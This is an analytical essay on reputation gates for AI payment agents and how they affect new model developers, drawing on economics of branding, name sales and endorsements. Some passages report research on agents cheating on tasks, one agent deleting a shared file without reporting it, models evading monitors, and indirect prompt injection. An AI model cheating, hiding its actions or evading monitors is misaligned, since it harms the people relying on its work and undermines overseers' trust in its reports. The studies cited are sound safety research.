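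Small developers also cause less damage in total. An incumbent exactly at the network's limit has ten serious failures a day, while a newcomer that fails ten times as often per task has one every five days. An individual customer cares about the failure rate per task, because it could lose money on the next payment. But for a regulator worried about total harm, the newcomer's small size already provides much of the protection a probation period would.

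A cap on size can preserve that protection as the newcomer grows. In July 2026, the US government allowed Zoox to charge for rides in cars without a steering wheel, but limited the approval to 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). The cap leaves Zoox plenty of room to expand from 105 cars while limiting how many vehicles an undiscovered fault could affect. Such faults are a real concern for Zoox, which recalled its whole fleet that summer over an incident at a fire scene (Popa, 2026, *Zoox published its safety maths weeks after a fleet recall*).

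A payment network could similarly let a newcomer's agent make up to 200 unsupervised payments a day, each of at most $100. Losses could not exceed $20,000 a day, whether or not the agent behaved differently under supervision. If the network checked who owned each agent, so that nobody could claim more than one allowance, an honest newcomer could sell unsupervised work from its first day.

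## Whether the record belongs to the model, the agent or the developer

In the payment example, the network credits every task to the developer that trained the model, whichever version did the work. When a startup's invoice agent pays 10,000 bills without a serious failure, the network could instead credit the version of the language model inside the agent, the agent as the startup set it up, or the startup as deployer. The choice affects how well the record predicts performance on the next task, and it determines which newcomers start from zero and how often.

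### What past behaviour predicts in each case

A model version is easy to identify because its weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same. The tasks it does for different customers can therefore count toward a single record, which helps a new developer that finds several customers. If 50 customers each gave its model 200 tasks a day, the model would complete 30,000 in three days.

But the same model can behave very differently under different instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution, fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models, however, cheated more when instructed not to. A model's clean record in one company's agent may therefore be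 a poor guide to its behaviour in another's.

A record for the configured agent, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools and memory, avoids this problem. It is the best predictor of the four as long as the configuration stays the same, but deployers change their agents frequently.

A deployer's record mainly reflects how carefully the firm tests its agents, how quickly it notices failures and what it does about them. These habits persist when the firm switches models, so an established deployer could adopt a newcomer's model and keep the permissions it has earned. This helps new model developers but is risky for the network, because a deployer could also replace a reliable model with a cheaper, less reliable one.

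A developer's record likewise reflects its staff, training methods and safety testing, much of which it will use again for its next model.

| The record belongs to | New model developer | Startup using an incumbent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Starts from zero at every release | Has the incumbent's record from the first day |
| Configured agent | Starts from zero at every change | Starts from zero at every change |
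| Deployer | Can enter through established deployers | Starts from zero once |
| Developer | Starts from zero once | Has the incumbent's record from the first day |

### Whether an agent can have a reputation at all

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot work for agents built on language models, because these agents lack a lasting identity. They list eight conditions that a reputation system needs:

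- The rated party stays the same over time.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- The same parties deal with each other repeatedly.
- Both the rated party and the community remember what happened.
- Others can observe its behaviour or get reliable reports of it.
- Losing its reputation hurts it.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others learn from seeing it punished.

People meet these conditions fairly well because each person has one lasting body that can suffer and is hard to copy. An agent's operator can replace its parts one by one while keeping its name the same. Hu and colleagues compare this with an aircraft's tail number, which is useful because changes to an airframe require a new certification and leave physical traces. Changes to an agent may leave no traces that a customer can see. An operator could earn a good rating with one model and then quietly install another,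 or somebody could copy a trusted agent and alter the copy.

This is a serious problem for a record attached to an agent's name. It is less serious for gates in general, because several of the eight conditions matter only if the aim is to deter misconduct. Crash statistics for a type of car are useful even though a bad rating cannot change how the car behaves. Customers can learn from an agent's record in the same way if the agent stays the same and somebody notices its failures.

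Hu and colleagues accept that sanctions can deter misconduct by today's commercial services, because these have identifiable operators whom sanctions can reach. They expect this to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the person blamed may have had little control over what happened. Eventually some agents may have no responsible owner, for example because their owner abandoned them or another agent created them.

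A payment network can keep out agents without an owner by requiring a verified firm to accept liability for each agent. Long chains of delegation are harder. The network could hold the firm that presents an agent responsible for everyone further down the chain, giving that firm a reason to check its suppliers. But the firm might choose only suppliers it already knew, which would again hurt newcomers.

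Hu and colleagues also consider the objection that companies have reputations without having bodies. They answer that the people behind a company lose money or their jobs when it misbehaves. This is true, but it is also a good reason to attach the record to the company. Another objection is that models are becoming safer. Hu and colleagues reply that good behaviour belongs to one configuration and may be lost when that configuration changes. They also think it would not be enough for agents to learn continually from experience. Such agents might respond to punishment, but their behaviour would keep changing, so their past would predict less.

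Their proposed remedy includes tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration. Any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change must be to count. Taken literally, the rule would reset an agent's record whenever it stored a new memory, which might be after every task.

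### New versions and the 30,000-task threshold

Resetting the record only when the developer releases a new model is more practical, but it could keep a small developer under supervision permanently. If the newcomer releases a model every 60 days, each version completes

$$60 \times 200 = 12{,}000 \text{ tasks}$$

and retires 18,000 tasks short of the threshold. The incumbent loses about seven hours per release. To pass, the newcomer would have to find customers for 500 tasks a day or keep the same model on sale for more than 150 days while its rivals improved theirs.

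Developers sometimes release models less than sixty days apart. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, announced on September 2, 2026, was the company's third Flash release in six weeks, according to *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026). A developer that released a model every three weeks would need more than 1,400 tasks a day to get each model through the gate.

Resets can also discourage repairs. Suppose the newcomer discovers a security flaw on day 140, when its model has 28,000 clean tasks. If the repair counts as a new version, fixing the flaw immediately would erase 140 days of progress, so the newcomer may be tempted to wait ten more days. The incumbent would never have to wait more than a few hours.

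If the developer's record carries over in full, the newcomer waits 150 days once and then keeps its permission through later releases. The incumbent skips probation for every new model. Both are better off than under resets, and the newcomer gains far more. But full carryover is less safe, because when the newcomer passes on day 150, its current model has done only 6,000 of the 30,000 tasks. By the rule of three, that is only enough to show that the model's failure rate is below one in 2,000.

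A bad new model from the incumbent would do more damage. If it failed seriously once in 1,000 tasks and could act alone immediately, it would cause about 100 serious failures on its first day. If the record were reset, reviewers would check its first tasks, and it would have almost no chance of completing 30,000 in a row without a serious failure.

Carrying over a fixed percentage of the record favours the incumbent, though it looks like a fair compromise. If half carried over, the newcomer's count would approach 24,000 but never reach the 30,000 tasks the gate requires. The incumbent completes 6 million tasks in 60 days, so even 1% of its record would be 60,000 tasks, twice the requirement.

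Discounting old evidence causes a similar problem. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a system in which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Each rating loses half its weight every three days, so a service's old ratings don't protect it for long if it gets worse. In simulations, the system detected 95% of agents that gave correct answers at first and later switched to wrong ones.

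With the same three-day half-life, however, the newcomer's record in the payment example would level off at the equivalent of about 870 tasks, because old tasks would fade as fast as the newcomer completed new ones. Reaching 30,000 would require a half-life longer than 104 days. Cairn itself doesn't have this problem, because two good, recent ratings based on direct use are enough for it to start recommending a service. Two ratings may be enough for choosing a data source, but they can't rule out a rare payment failure.

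### Whether a developer's models resemble one another

How much of a record should carry over depends on how similar a developer's models are. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of AI safety tests, offers some evidence. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

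| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal, and the others from Gray Swan.

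Knowing who developed a model gives a customer some idea of how often it cheats. Of 20 models, the seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's two newest models had almost the same rate. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, which came out eleven weeks later. A network that gave both models Google's average rate would have been far too lenient with Flash and too strict with Neon.

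Google's two models are from different generations, and Flash is a separate product line, so they may have less in common than two successive versions of the same model. The two Claude Opus models are a closer match, but their rates still differ by a factor of more than three. The estimates are imprecise, but the difference is probably real, because the other Opus model's rate of 14.1% is well outside the confidence interval for Opus 5.5, which runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

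A developer's results also vary by type of risk. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A payment network has to worry about both risks, and a single score per developer would hide the difference.

A new version that is better at evading monitors could also look like an improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to count cheating in its own tests, and it treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

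### What brands suggest about carrying trust over

Economists have studied a similar question about umbrella branding, where a company sells several products under one name. A customer who likes the company's cameras has to decide whether to expect its photocopiers to be good too.

*Optimal Brand Umbrella Size* (Cabral, 2007) distinguishes several explanations of why such names might work. In a 1988 model by Birger Wernerfelt, sharing a name is costly and only firms with good new products find it worthwhile, so the established name works like a bond. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Brand Alliances as Signals of Product Quality* cites Wernerfelt's point that a false signal leaves its sender worse off than no signal.

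Cabral's 2000 model assumes that the quality of one of a firm's products is linked to the quality of its others. Customers learn about the new product from the old one, and the new product's performance also changes what they think of the old one. *On the Signaling and Feedback Effects of Umbrella Branding* (Thal, 2007) found that a shared name can signal such a link even if the products have no technology in common.

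A simple calculation shows how the strength of the link affects a gate. Let $k$ be the chance that a new model is like the developer's previous one. Otherwise, its quality is a fresh draw, with a 50% chance of being good. Then

$$P(\text{new model good} \mid \text{previous model good}) = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

With $k = 0.8$ this is 90%, and after a bad model it is 10%. The good and bad agents from the earlier example, which fail once in 100,000 and once in 5,000 tasks, would then need the following numbers of clean tasks:

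| Developer's previous model | Chance that the new one is good | Clean tasks needed | Incumbent's wait | Newcomer's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 3,900 | 56 minutes | 20 days |
| None | 50% | 15,500 | 3.7 hours | 77 days |
| Bad | 10% | 27,000 | 6.5 hours | 135 days |

A developer with no record is better off here than one whose last model was bad, which seems right. The network also tests every new version, but a good record shortens the test.

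This would let the newcomer in despite its 60-day release cycle. Its first model would complete 12,000 clean tasks, too few to pass but enough to raise the second model's chance of being good to about 83%. The second model would then pass after roughly 37 days, and later ones after about 24. The newcomer would be under supervision about 40% of the time instead of all the time. If $k$ were zero, each version would be judged only on its own 12,000 tasks, and none would ever pass. A weaker link between a developer's models therefore strengthens the case for resets but worsens the outlook for small developers that release models often.

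A good record saves the incumbent less than three hours per release compared with having none, so the network can insist on testing each of the incumbent's new models while burdening it very little. But it matters a great deal to a small developer whether its earlier work counts.

### What a shared name puts at risk

A shared record can also affect how a developer behaves. In Cabral's 2007 model, customers cannot see how much care a firm takes, and a product sometimes fails even when the firm has been careful. Suppose customers have a one-in-four chance of discovering careless work on any one product. If a firm is careless with two products under separate names, it has a 25% chance of getting caught on each. If they share a name, and customers abandon both after any failure, the chance of losing everything is

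$$1 - 0.75^2 \approx 44\%$$

In Shapiro's formula, the extra charge that keeps a firm honest would fall from 24 cents a task to about 14. An incumbent with several products can therefore charge less than a firm with only one and still be trustworthy, which gives it another advantage over a newcomer.

Under this arrangement, a careful firm can lose both products through bad luck. If each product has a 2% chance of failing despite the firm's best efforts, the firm has about a 4% chance of losing both, because either failure is enough. Cabral found that the best arrangement depends on how much the firm values future income. For a fairly impatient firm, one name and strict punishment may be the only way to sustain quality. A more patient firm does better with separate names. For a very patient firm, a shared name is best again, because customers need to punish it only when both products fail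 at once.

A shared name does not always improve quality. Hakenes and Peitz (2004), in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, found that sharing a name leads a firm to switch from low to high quality when the chance of detecting low quality is in a middle range. If customers almost never notice bad work, the threat of losing sales of two products instead of one may still be too weak to make the firm improve. Some serious failures by AI agents could go unnoticed this often.

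Customers sometimes punish an established product when a new product with the same brand name fails. Rasmusen (2016) cites a study of one such failure, involving a brand with a sizeable market share, after which existing customers bought less of the original product.

A payment network could write this risk into its rules by letting a developer use its record to shorten probation for a new model, on the condition that a serious failure in the first months would also reduce the permissions of its existing models. A developer with doubts about the new model could put it through the full probation instead. Carrying trust over would then be risky for the developer, as in Wernerfelt's model. However, the penalty would have to matter to an incumbent that can rebuild its record in hours. For such a developer, a fixed period of supervision for its existing models would be a stronger penalty than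 a reset of its task count.

### A new model or a new company

Many new AI companies do not train models. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A startup that builds an invoice agent on Claude is new as a deployer, but its model may already have done millions of tasks for other firms.

If a network credits records to models, a startup that builds its agent on a model with a good record can pass the network's reputation gate on its first day. A startup that builds the same agent on a new developer's model has to wait until that model has a record. Most startups would probably choose the model with a record, so the new developer would lose some of the customers it needs to build its own. The gate could then let hundreds of new agent companies enter the market while making it harder for new developers to compete with the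 few that supply those companies' models.

Using an incumbent's model should not be enough to admit the startup, because the startup's instructions and tools are still untested. Kouremetis found that instructions alone could change the average cheating rate by a factor of almost four. The network could accept the model's record as partial evidence and require a shorter test of the finished agent.

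A startup also has little control over when its model changes. According to Hu and colleagues, cloud providers routinely update models without notice. If the record belonged to the configured agent and the provider updated the model every three weeks, a startup with 200 tasks a day would lose its progress after every 4,200 tasks. The provider might sell a competing invoice agent that passed the gate seven hours after the same update.

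## Passing a reputation to a newcomer

A developer that is new to one platform may have worked on another, a trusted firm may vouch for it, or it may buy the name of a firm that already has a record. The entrenchment argument assumes that a newcomer cannot get a record from anywhere else, but any of these could shorten its wait. The gatekeeper would then be relying on evidence about different work or about another firm.

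### Carrying a record to another platform or task

A record loses the least when it moves between platforms that offer the same work. If ten payment networks accepted one another's records, the newcomer in the payment example could qualify on all of them in 150 days instead of more than four years, while the incumbent would save less than three days.

Customers seem to give some weight to records imported from elsewhere. In *The duality of reputation portability*, Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner (2024) report an online experiment with 239 participants. Ratings that freelancers brought from another platform raised demand for their work, but less than ratings from the platform itself did.

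Transferring a reputation is useful only if both platforms measure the same thing. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of AI agents registered on more than one blockchain under the ERC-8004 standard and found no significant correlation. Customers on one blockchain could therefore learn almost nothing from an agent's good score on another, perhaps because reviewers used different scales and many reviews were fake.

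*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would nevertheless combine such scores into one. An agent can earn up to 7,000 points for its reviews, with full credit only once it has 1,024 of them, plus 500 points for each blockchain where it has a record, up to 2,000. Suppose a gate requires 7,000 points, the proposal's own example of a threshold. By this formula, an agent with perfect reviews needs about 380 of them if it works on one blockchain, but only 20 if it works on four. The bonus favours developers that can afford to operate on many blockchains. The system also counts only the blockchains that an agent's operator chooses to link, so the operator could leave out one where the agent did badly.

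Moving to a different type of task is harder. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, studied this with more than a million completed tasks on oDesk, the site where Pallais ran her experiment. They assumed a worker has a separate, hidden level of quality in each category of work. They estimated this quality from the worker's own ratings and those of others with similar histories. For example, ratings in data entry would help predict how well someone writes if people with similar data-entry ratings had gone on to write well.

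These predictions were up to 25% more accurate than ones based on simpler uses of feedback. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis concluded that sites should show employers a different score for the same worker depending on the job. In later work on 58,459 tasks, Kokkodis found that a more detailed reputation system was also better at identifying workers likely to underperform.

A payment network could use the same idea by counting related work at a discount. Suppose it counted each invoice check as a quarter of a payment. A developer with 60,000 clean invoice checks would start with credit for 15,000 tasks and wait 75 days instead of 150. To set the discount, the network would need data on agents that had done both kinds of work, and at first most of those agents would probably belong to incumbents.

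*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a stricter separation, in which an agent has a different "reputation card" for each type of task. In its example, two agents bid to audit a contract that controls $10 million. One has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security audits, which automated scanners checked. The other is newer and has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and human experts confirmed success in 85% of the audits. A single overall score would probably favour the older agent. Under the proposal, the newer agent wins because debugging experience does not count and an expert's review counts for more than a scan.

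This is encouraging for newcomers that specialise, but with only 30 audits, the newer agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. The design is also purely conceptual, and Chishti and colleagues leave open how an agent with no cards should get started.

Separate cards keep an established developer from using its coding record to skip probation in payments. This could matter a good deal, since most entrants to a submarket on eBay already sold elsewhere on the site. Finer categories also predict performance better, but every extra card adds a probation period, which takes a small developer much longer to complete. If the network divided payments into five types and required 30,000 tasks of each, the incumbent would need a day and a half to qualify for all five, and the newcomer would need more than two years.

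### Being vouched for

A newcomer that has never worked anywhere could still ask others to vouch for it. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, describe a system called RepuLink that turns endorsements into a starting score. The members' reputations add up to 1, and a newcomer's first score, before a small adjustment to keep the total at 1, is

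$$R_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\sum_i E_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the reputation of endorser $i$, $E_i$ is the share of its endorsements that goes to the newcomer, and $\alpha$ is the weight the system gives to feedback from actual work.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and an incumbent with a reputation of 0.10 endorses the newcomer and four others equally. The newcomer starts with

$$0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.008$$

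An ordinary member with a reputation of 0.005 that did the same would add only 0.0004. If the threshold were 0.008, the newcomer would need support from one such incumbent or twenty ordinary members.

No single incumbent can therefore block a newcomer. A newcomer without endorsers starts at zero, but it can still rise if reputable customers give it work and rate it well. But incumbents as a group have much more influence, because the formula weights every endorsement by the endorser's reputation. If a few incumbents held most of the reputation and all refused to endorse the newcomer, it might not find enough support elsewhere.

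They would have reasons to refuse even if they did not compete with the newcomer. An endorser divides a fixed amount of support among its partners, so adding a fifth cuts the share of each of the other four from 25% to 20%. Endorsers also earn a reward proportional to $1-e^{-\lambda P}$, where $P$ is a partner's accumulated positive feedback, so they gain more by endorsing a firm that is already trusted. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a partner with 1,000 points of positive feedback brings nearly the full reward, while a newcomer with 20 points brings 18% of it.

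When customers complain about a member, RepuLink lowers the reputation of the members who endorsed it and, to a lesser extent, of those who endorsed them. Wu and Konstantinidis simulated seven members over 30 rounds. Two of them performed equally well, each receiving positive ratings 60% of the time, but one had endorsed a reliable member and the other an unreliable one. The reputation of the one that endorsed the reliable member rose from 0.80 to about 0.87, while the other's fell from 0.80 to about 0.60.

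In tests on data from two Bitcoin trading sites, penalties left most members' ranks nearly unchanged, while rewards caused most of the reordering. About nine in ten ratings on these sites were positive, so there was little to punish. The endorsements came from a separate review site. Wu and Konstantinidis left resistance to deliberate manipulation for later research.

A higher weight $\alpha$ can make the ranking of existing members more accurate, but it lowers a newcomer's starting score. On one of the two datasets, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the chance that the system ranked a high-reputation member above a low-reputation one from 74% to 81%. In the example, the same change would cut the newcomer's starting score from 0.018 to 0.002.

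In RepuLink's own test, new members with reputable endorsers started with high scores, as the formula guarantees. The test did not measure whether they went on to deserve those scores, which depends on how selective endorsers are. An endorsement from an endorser that vouches for everyone who asks is no evidence that a newcomer is good. But suppose half of all newcomers are good, and an endorser vouches for 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An endorsed newcomer then has a 90% chance of being good, and by the earlier calculation its wait falls from 77 days to 20.

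Customers who have tested an agent privately are probably better endorsers than the developer's rivals, because they know something about the agent and benefit from having another supplier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a reputable AI consortium could issue the skill credentials in their design. Newcomers would benefit if the consortium tested every applicant on the same terms, but a consortium run by incumbents could let its members jointly control entry.

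### Buying a name

A developer that nobody will vouch for might buy a firm that has a record, or just its name. In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) modelled a market in which a firm's name is its only asset and customers cannot see when the name is sold. Firms will pay for a good name because customers pay more to whoever uses it. Tadelis found that names are always traded in this model, and that less able firms always buy some of the good ones.

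Able firms are more likely to keep a good name good, which gives them a reason to outbid other firms for one. But they have less need to buy one, because they are also more likely to build a good name from nothing. Using a related model, Tadelis (2001) found in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* that the most able firms cannot distinguish themselves by the names they buy. A name still carries some information, because its price rises after a success and falls after a failure.

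Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, added the decision to enter the market. Providers in their model work for two periods and then retire, and they differ only in how likely they are to succeed at a task. Customers pay in advance. A provider that fails can drop its name and take a new one.

Suppose a successful task is worth $9 to the customer, a failed one is worth nothing, and providers' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If names can't be sold, providers with one past success succeed two times in three on average, so customers pay them $6. Providers with new names are either newcomers or have just failed, so customers pay them $4.

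If retiring providers sell successful names to a random mix of newcomers and providers that have just failed, half of the successful names belong to buyers who are no better than the average provider with a new name. Customers cannot tell which names were sold, so they pay $5.

| | No sales of names | Sales allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay a provider with a new name | $4 | $4 |
| Customers pay a provider with a successful name | $6 | $5 |
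| Price of a successful name | – | $1 |

The name costs $1 because it lets its buyer charge $1 more for one period. After that period, a provider has a successful name if it succeeded and a worthless one if it failed, whether it bought the name or started with a new one. A bought name is therefore worth $1 to good and bad providers alike.

Selling names also delays part of a good provider's income. If names can't be sold, a provider that always succeeds earns $4 and then $6. If they can, it earns $4, then $5, and then $1 from selling its name when it retires. Both add up to $10, but if money loses 10% of its value each period, the delay reduces the total from $9.40 to $9.31, or by about 1%. Marvel and Ye conclude that trade in names typically reduces entry, although one would expect the prospect of selling a name to encourage it. The first generation of providers gains, however, because it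 can sell its names without having competed against users of bought ones.

Whether less entry is harmful depends on the cost of entry. If entry is cheap, too many weak providers come in. A provider that succeeds a tenth of the time delivers 90 cents of value on average but still collects $4 under a new name. Allowing sales keeps some of these providers out. If entry is expensive, too few good providers come in, and banning sales helps by attracting more. By this reasoning, a ban would suit developers that train their own models at great cost, while sales might help among startups that rent a model and can open within weeks.

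Newcomers in Marvel and Ye's model can start work immediately at a lower price, whereas the payment network keeps newcomers under supervision until they pass its gate. Buying a name that has already passed would save a newcomer the entire wait, so sales of names could increase entry to the network. Marvel and Ye also assume that ability is fixed, and they note that the hope of selling a good name might make providers work harder.

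Sales can weaken deterrence too. In the earlier example, a 26-month probation period was just long enough to deter a theft of 200, because waiting cost the thief about 204. If the thief could buy another name that had already passed the gate for 150, stealing would be profitable again. An honest newcomer would pay up to 204 for that name, and if competition among buyers pushed the price that high, theft would again be unprofitable. The seller would then receive money that probation wastes. But the network would still have no information about the buyer's agent, which has done none of the 30,000 tasks.

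Trademark law offers a possible compromise. Marvel and Ye explain that US law lets a firm sell a trademark only together with the right to make the product, while the international TRIPS agreement on intellectual property lets the firm sell the trademark alone. A payment network could follow the US rule and let a record pass to a buyer only with the model and the systems that produced it. A buyer that took over the whole business and left it unchanged would have a reasonable claim to its record.

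### Agent identities that can be sold

ERC-8004 makes the sale of a name technically simple. The first draft, *ERC-8004* by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), mentioned transferable tokens only as a possible future direction. A later version of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, makes each agent's identity a token that its owner can transfer. Reviews are attached to the identity number, so they stay with the token when it is transferred. Gatta and colleagues point out that the token identifies the agent on the blockchain but does not establish who is economically accountable for it.

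Transfers are common, but most do not look like sales of reputations. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all of which registered on a single day. Over roughly the next two weeks, 1,816 of them were transferred a total of 1,961 times. About 83% of these transfers took place within a day and a half of the first registration, when few agents could have earned a record. Ten weeks after launch, only 628 of the 10,000 had any reviews.

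Many transfers may simply be platforms handing out identities they registered in bulk. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, had received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses.

A sale of the token itself is also visible. The blockchain records every transfer, and the standard clears the agent's payment address, so the new owner has to prove that it controls another one. In Tadelis's model, by contrast, customers cannot see the sale. A gatekeeper could count only the reviews an agent received after its last transfer. Anyone who bought a reputation would then have to start again, without any loss to someone who got an unused identity from a platform.

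Other arrangements make a sale harder to notice. A related Ethereum standard, *ERC-8217*, ties an agent's identity to a "master" token. Whoever buys the master token gains control of the agent, but the ERC-8004 ownership record stays the same. Customers who checked only that record would miss the sale, though they could discover it by looking up the master token.

TAP would make identities non-transferable so that nobody can inherit trust they did not earn. This would stop sales of the token, but an owner could still sell the company or hand over the private key, the secret code that controls the identity. A buyer of the key takes a risk, because the seller may have kept a copy. But customers would not see the change of owner, as in Tadelis's model. A gatekeeper may be safer allowing open transfers that reset the record than banning transfers, which encourages hidden ones.

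### Copied models and imitations

A new AI agent can also inherit something like a reputation without any sale or endorsement. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and 50 companies use the model to make payments, completing 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. A new startup then downloads the same weights and builds its own payment agent. Copying the weights passes on the model's skill more completely than any human freelancer could pass on theirs.

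The startup's agent should inherit the evidence about the model, because it runs the same model. The network can confirm this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights, which differ if even one number has changed. As with a rented model, the startup's own instructions and tools are untested, so the record can shorten its probation but not eliminate it. If there is an 80% chance that its agent behaves like the others, it needs 3,900 clean tasks instead of 15,500, the same as a new model from a developer with a good record.

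A startup running a model that other companies have already used should not inherit those companies' reputations for supervising their agents carefully or paying for mistakes. Model weights can't be held liable if the startup steals, so any deterrence has to come from the startup's own liability. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends linking an agent's identity to its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and the evidence of its past behaviour. If each entry in a record included these details, the network could count the model's past tasks without treating the startup as an experienced operator.

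News of failures should be shared in the same way. If one company's agent fails because of its weights, the network should review all the copies, since they share faults. A retrained copy's tasks should count towards a new record, because its fingerprint no longer matches and even a small amount of training could have removed a safeguard.

A model trained on another model's outputs, which is called distillation, has a much weaker claim to that model's reputation. Suppose a newcomer collects 50,000 answers from a trusted model and trains its own model to imitate them. If the trusted model fails seriously once in 100,000 tasks, the collection probably contains no serious failures. But it may contain few of the rare, difficult cases in which a weaker model would fail, so the new model could match the trusted one on ordinary invoices and still handle an unusual fraud quite differently.

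The new model's developer should therefore get no credit for the trusted model's 30,000 tasks. The resemblance might justify a somewhat higher initial probability that the new model is good, if tests support it. The network could replay 30,000 old tasks in a sandbox and compare the two models' answers. If the new model made no serious errors that the old one had avoided, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors below one in 10,000 on tasks of that kind. The newcomer could take this test without having any customers, but it would need access to the old tasks, which the incumbent or the network probably holds.

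Imitation is also harder to verify than copying, since no fingerprint shows which model produced the training data. If the network gave credit for it anyway, newcomers would have a reason to exaggerate how much they had learned from a trusted model, and that model's developer would in effect endorse them without having agreed to. The network still has good reason to test imitators for the trusted model's known faults, such as obeying instructions hidden in invoices, even though it gave them no credit for the model's successes.

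## What a newcomer can offer in place of a record

Gatekeepers could accept other things in place of a record, although the entrenchment argument assumes they don't. A platform can start every newcomer with a positive score, or let it take a demanding test before it has any customers. The newcomer can put up money or buy insurance. Somebody else can pay for the supervised tasks that would build its record.

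### A positive score on the first day

Starting credit is a good score that a newcomer gets before it has done anything. New drivers in many countries, for example, start with a full set of licence points and lose them for offences. Some companies rate their suppliers the same way.

Governments have disagreed about how to treat firms without a track record. American federal agencies must consider a contractor's past performance when awarding new work, while the European Union until recently barred its public buyers from doing so, with minor exceptions. US senators worried that the American rule kept out small firms. A 2011 government review of dozens of contract awards found only one in which bidders lacked relevant past performance, which may mean that firms without any had stopped bidding.

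*Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) tested the senators' worry in a laboratory in Rome with 243 participants. Each game had three auctions for a contract, and the lowest bid won. Two established firms competed in the first two auctions. After each auction, the winner chose between high quality, which cost €2.00, and low quality, which cost €1.50. Before the third auction, a newcomer decided whether to compete or take €1 for staying out. The newcomer had a cost advantage only at low quality, which cost it 12.5 cents.

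In one version of the game, past quality made no difference. In the other three, a firm that had just delivered high quality received double its bid if it won the next auction. The newcomer had no past quality to reward, so the experimenters gave it a fixed score. Depending on the version, a winning newcomer received its bid, one and a half times its bid, or double its bid.

A firm with the bonus could bid as little as 75 cents and still cover its €1.50 cost. To win, the newcomer had to bid 74 cents. With no bonus, it would then earn about 62 cents, less than the €1 it would get for staying out.

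| Rule | Newcomer's profit against a rival with good past quality | Newcomers that entered | Winners that delivered high quality | Average price, with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past quality ignored | €1.37 | 61% | 11% | €1.90 |
| Quality rewarded, newcomer gets no bonus | €0.62 | 42% | 51% | €2.08 |
| Quality rewarded, newcomer gets half the bonus | €0.99 | 69% | 48% | €1.98 |
| Quality rewarded, newcomer gets the full bonus | €1.36 | 67% | 49% | €2.14 |

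Entry fell by 19 percentage points when newcomers were scored at zero, but only 42 people played that version and the fall could be due to chance. The increases in entry with half or full bonuses were smaller but statistically significant. Quality rose more than fourfold under every rule that rewarded it. With the half bonus, Butler and colleagues could not distinguish the price from the price without any bonuses, while with the full bonus buyers paid about 12% more.

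Nearly all the extra quality came from the established firms. The game ended after the third auction, so a newcomer that won it had no financial reason to do good work, and under the three bonus rules only 9% to 17% of winners in that auction delivered high quality. The experiment suggests that buyers can help newcomers without weakening established firms' incentives, but it provides no evidence that newcomers deserve the help. Butler and colleagues also cite a field study by Decarolis, Pacini and Spagnolo, in which a large utility company announced that it would rate its suppliers. Quality improved without a matching rise in price. This supports the experiment's result on quality and cost, but not its result on entry.

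An undeserved score costs a buyer some money in an auction, but at a gate it reduces safety. Suppose the payment network credited every newcomer with 15,000 of the 30,000 tasks it requires. The wait would fall from 150 days to 75, but the network would have results from only 15,000 real tasks, enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000. A developer that misbehaved could also collect the credit again under a new name, unless the network checked who owned each developer. Starting credit is safer where it only helps a newcomer compete for supervised work, for example through lower platform fees.

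A ranking can give newcomers a positive score and still leave them without work. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, which ranks AI agents by how often others use them and how well they perform. Each agent $j$ has a usage score of at least

$$x_j \ge (1-\alpha)\,v_j$$

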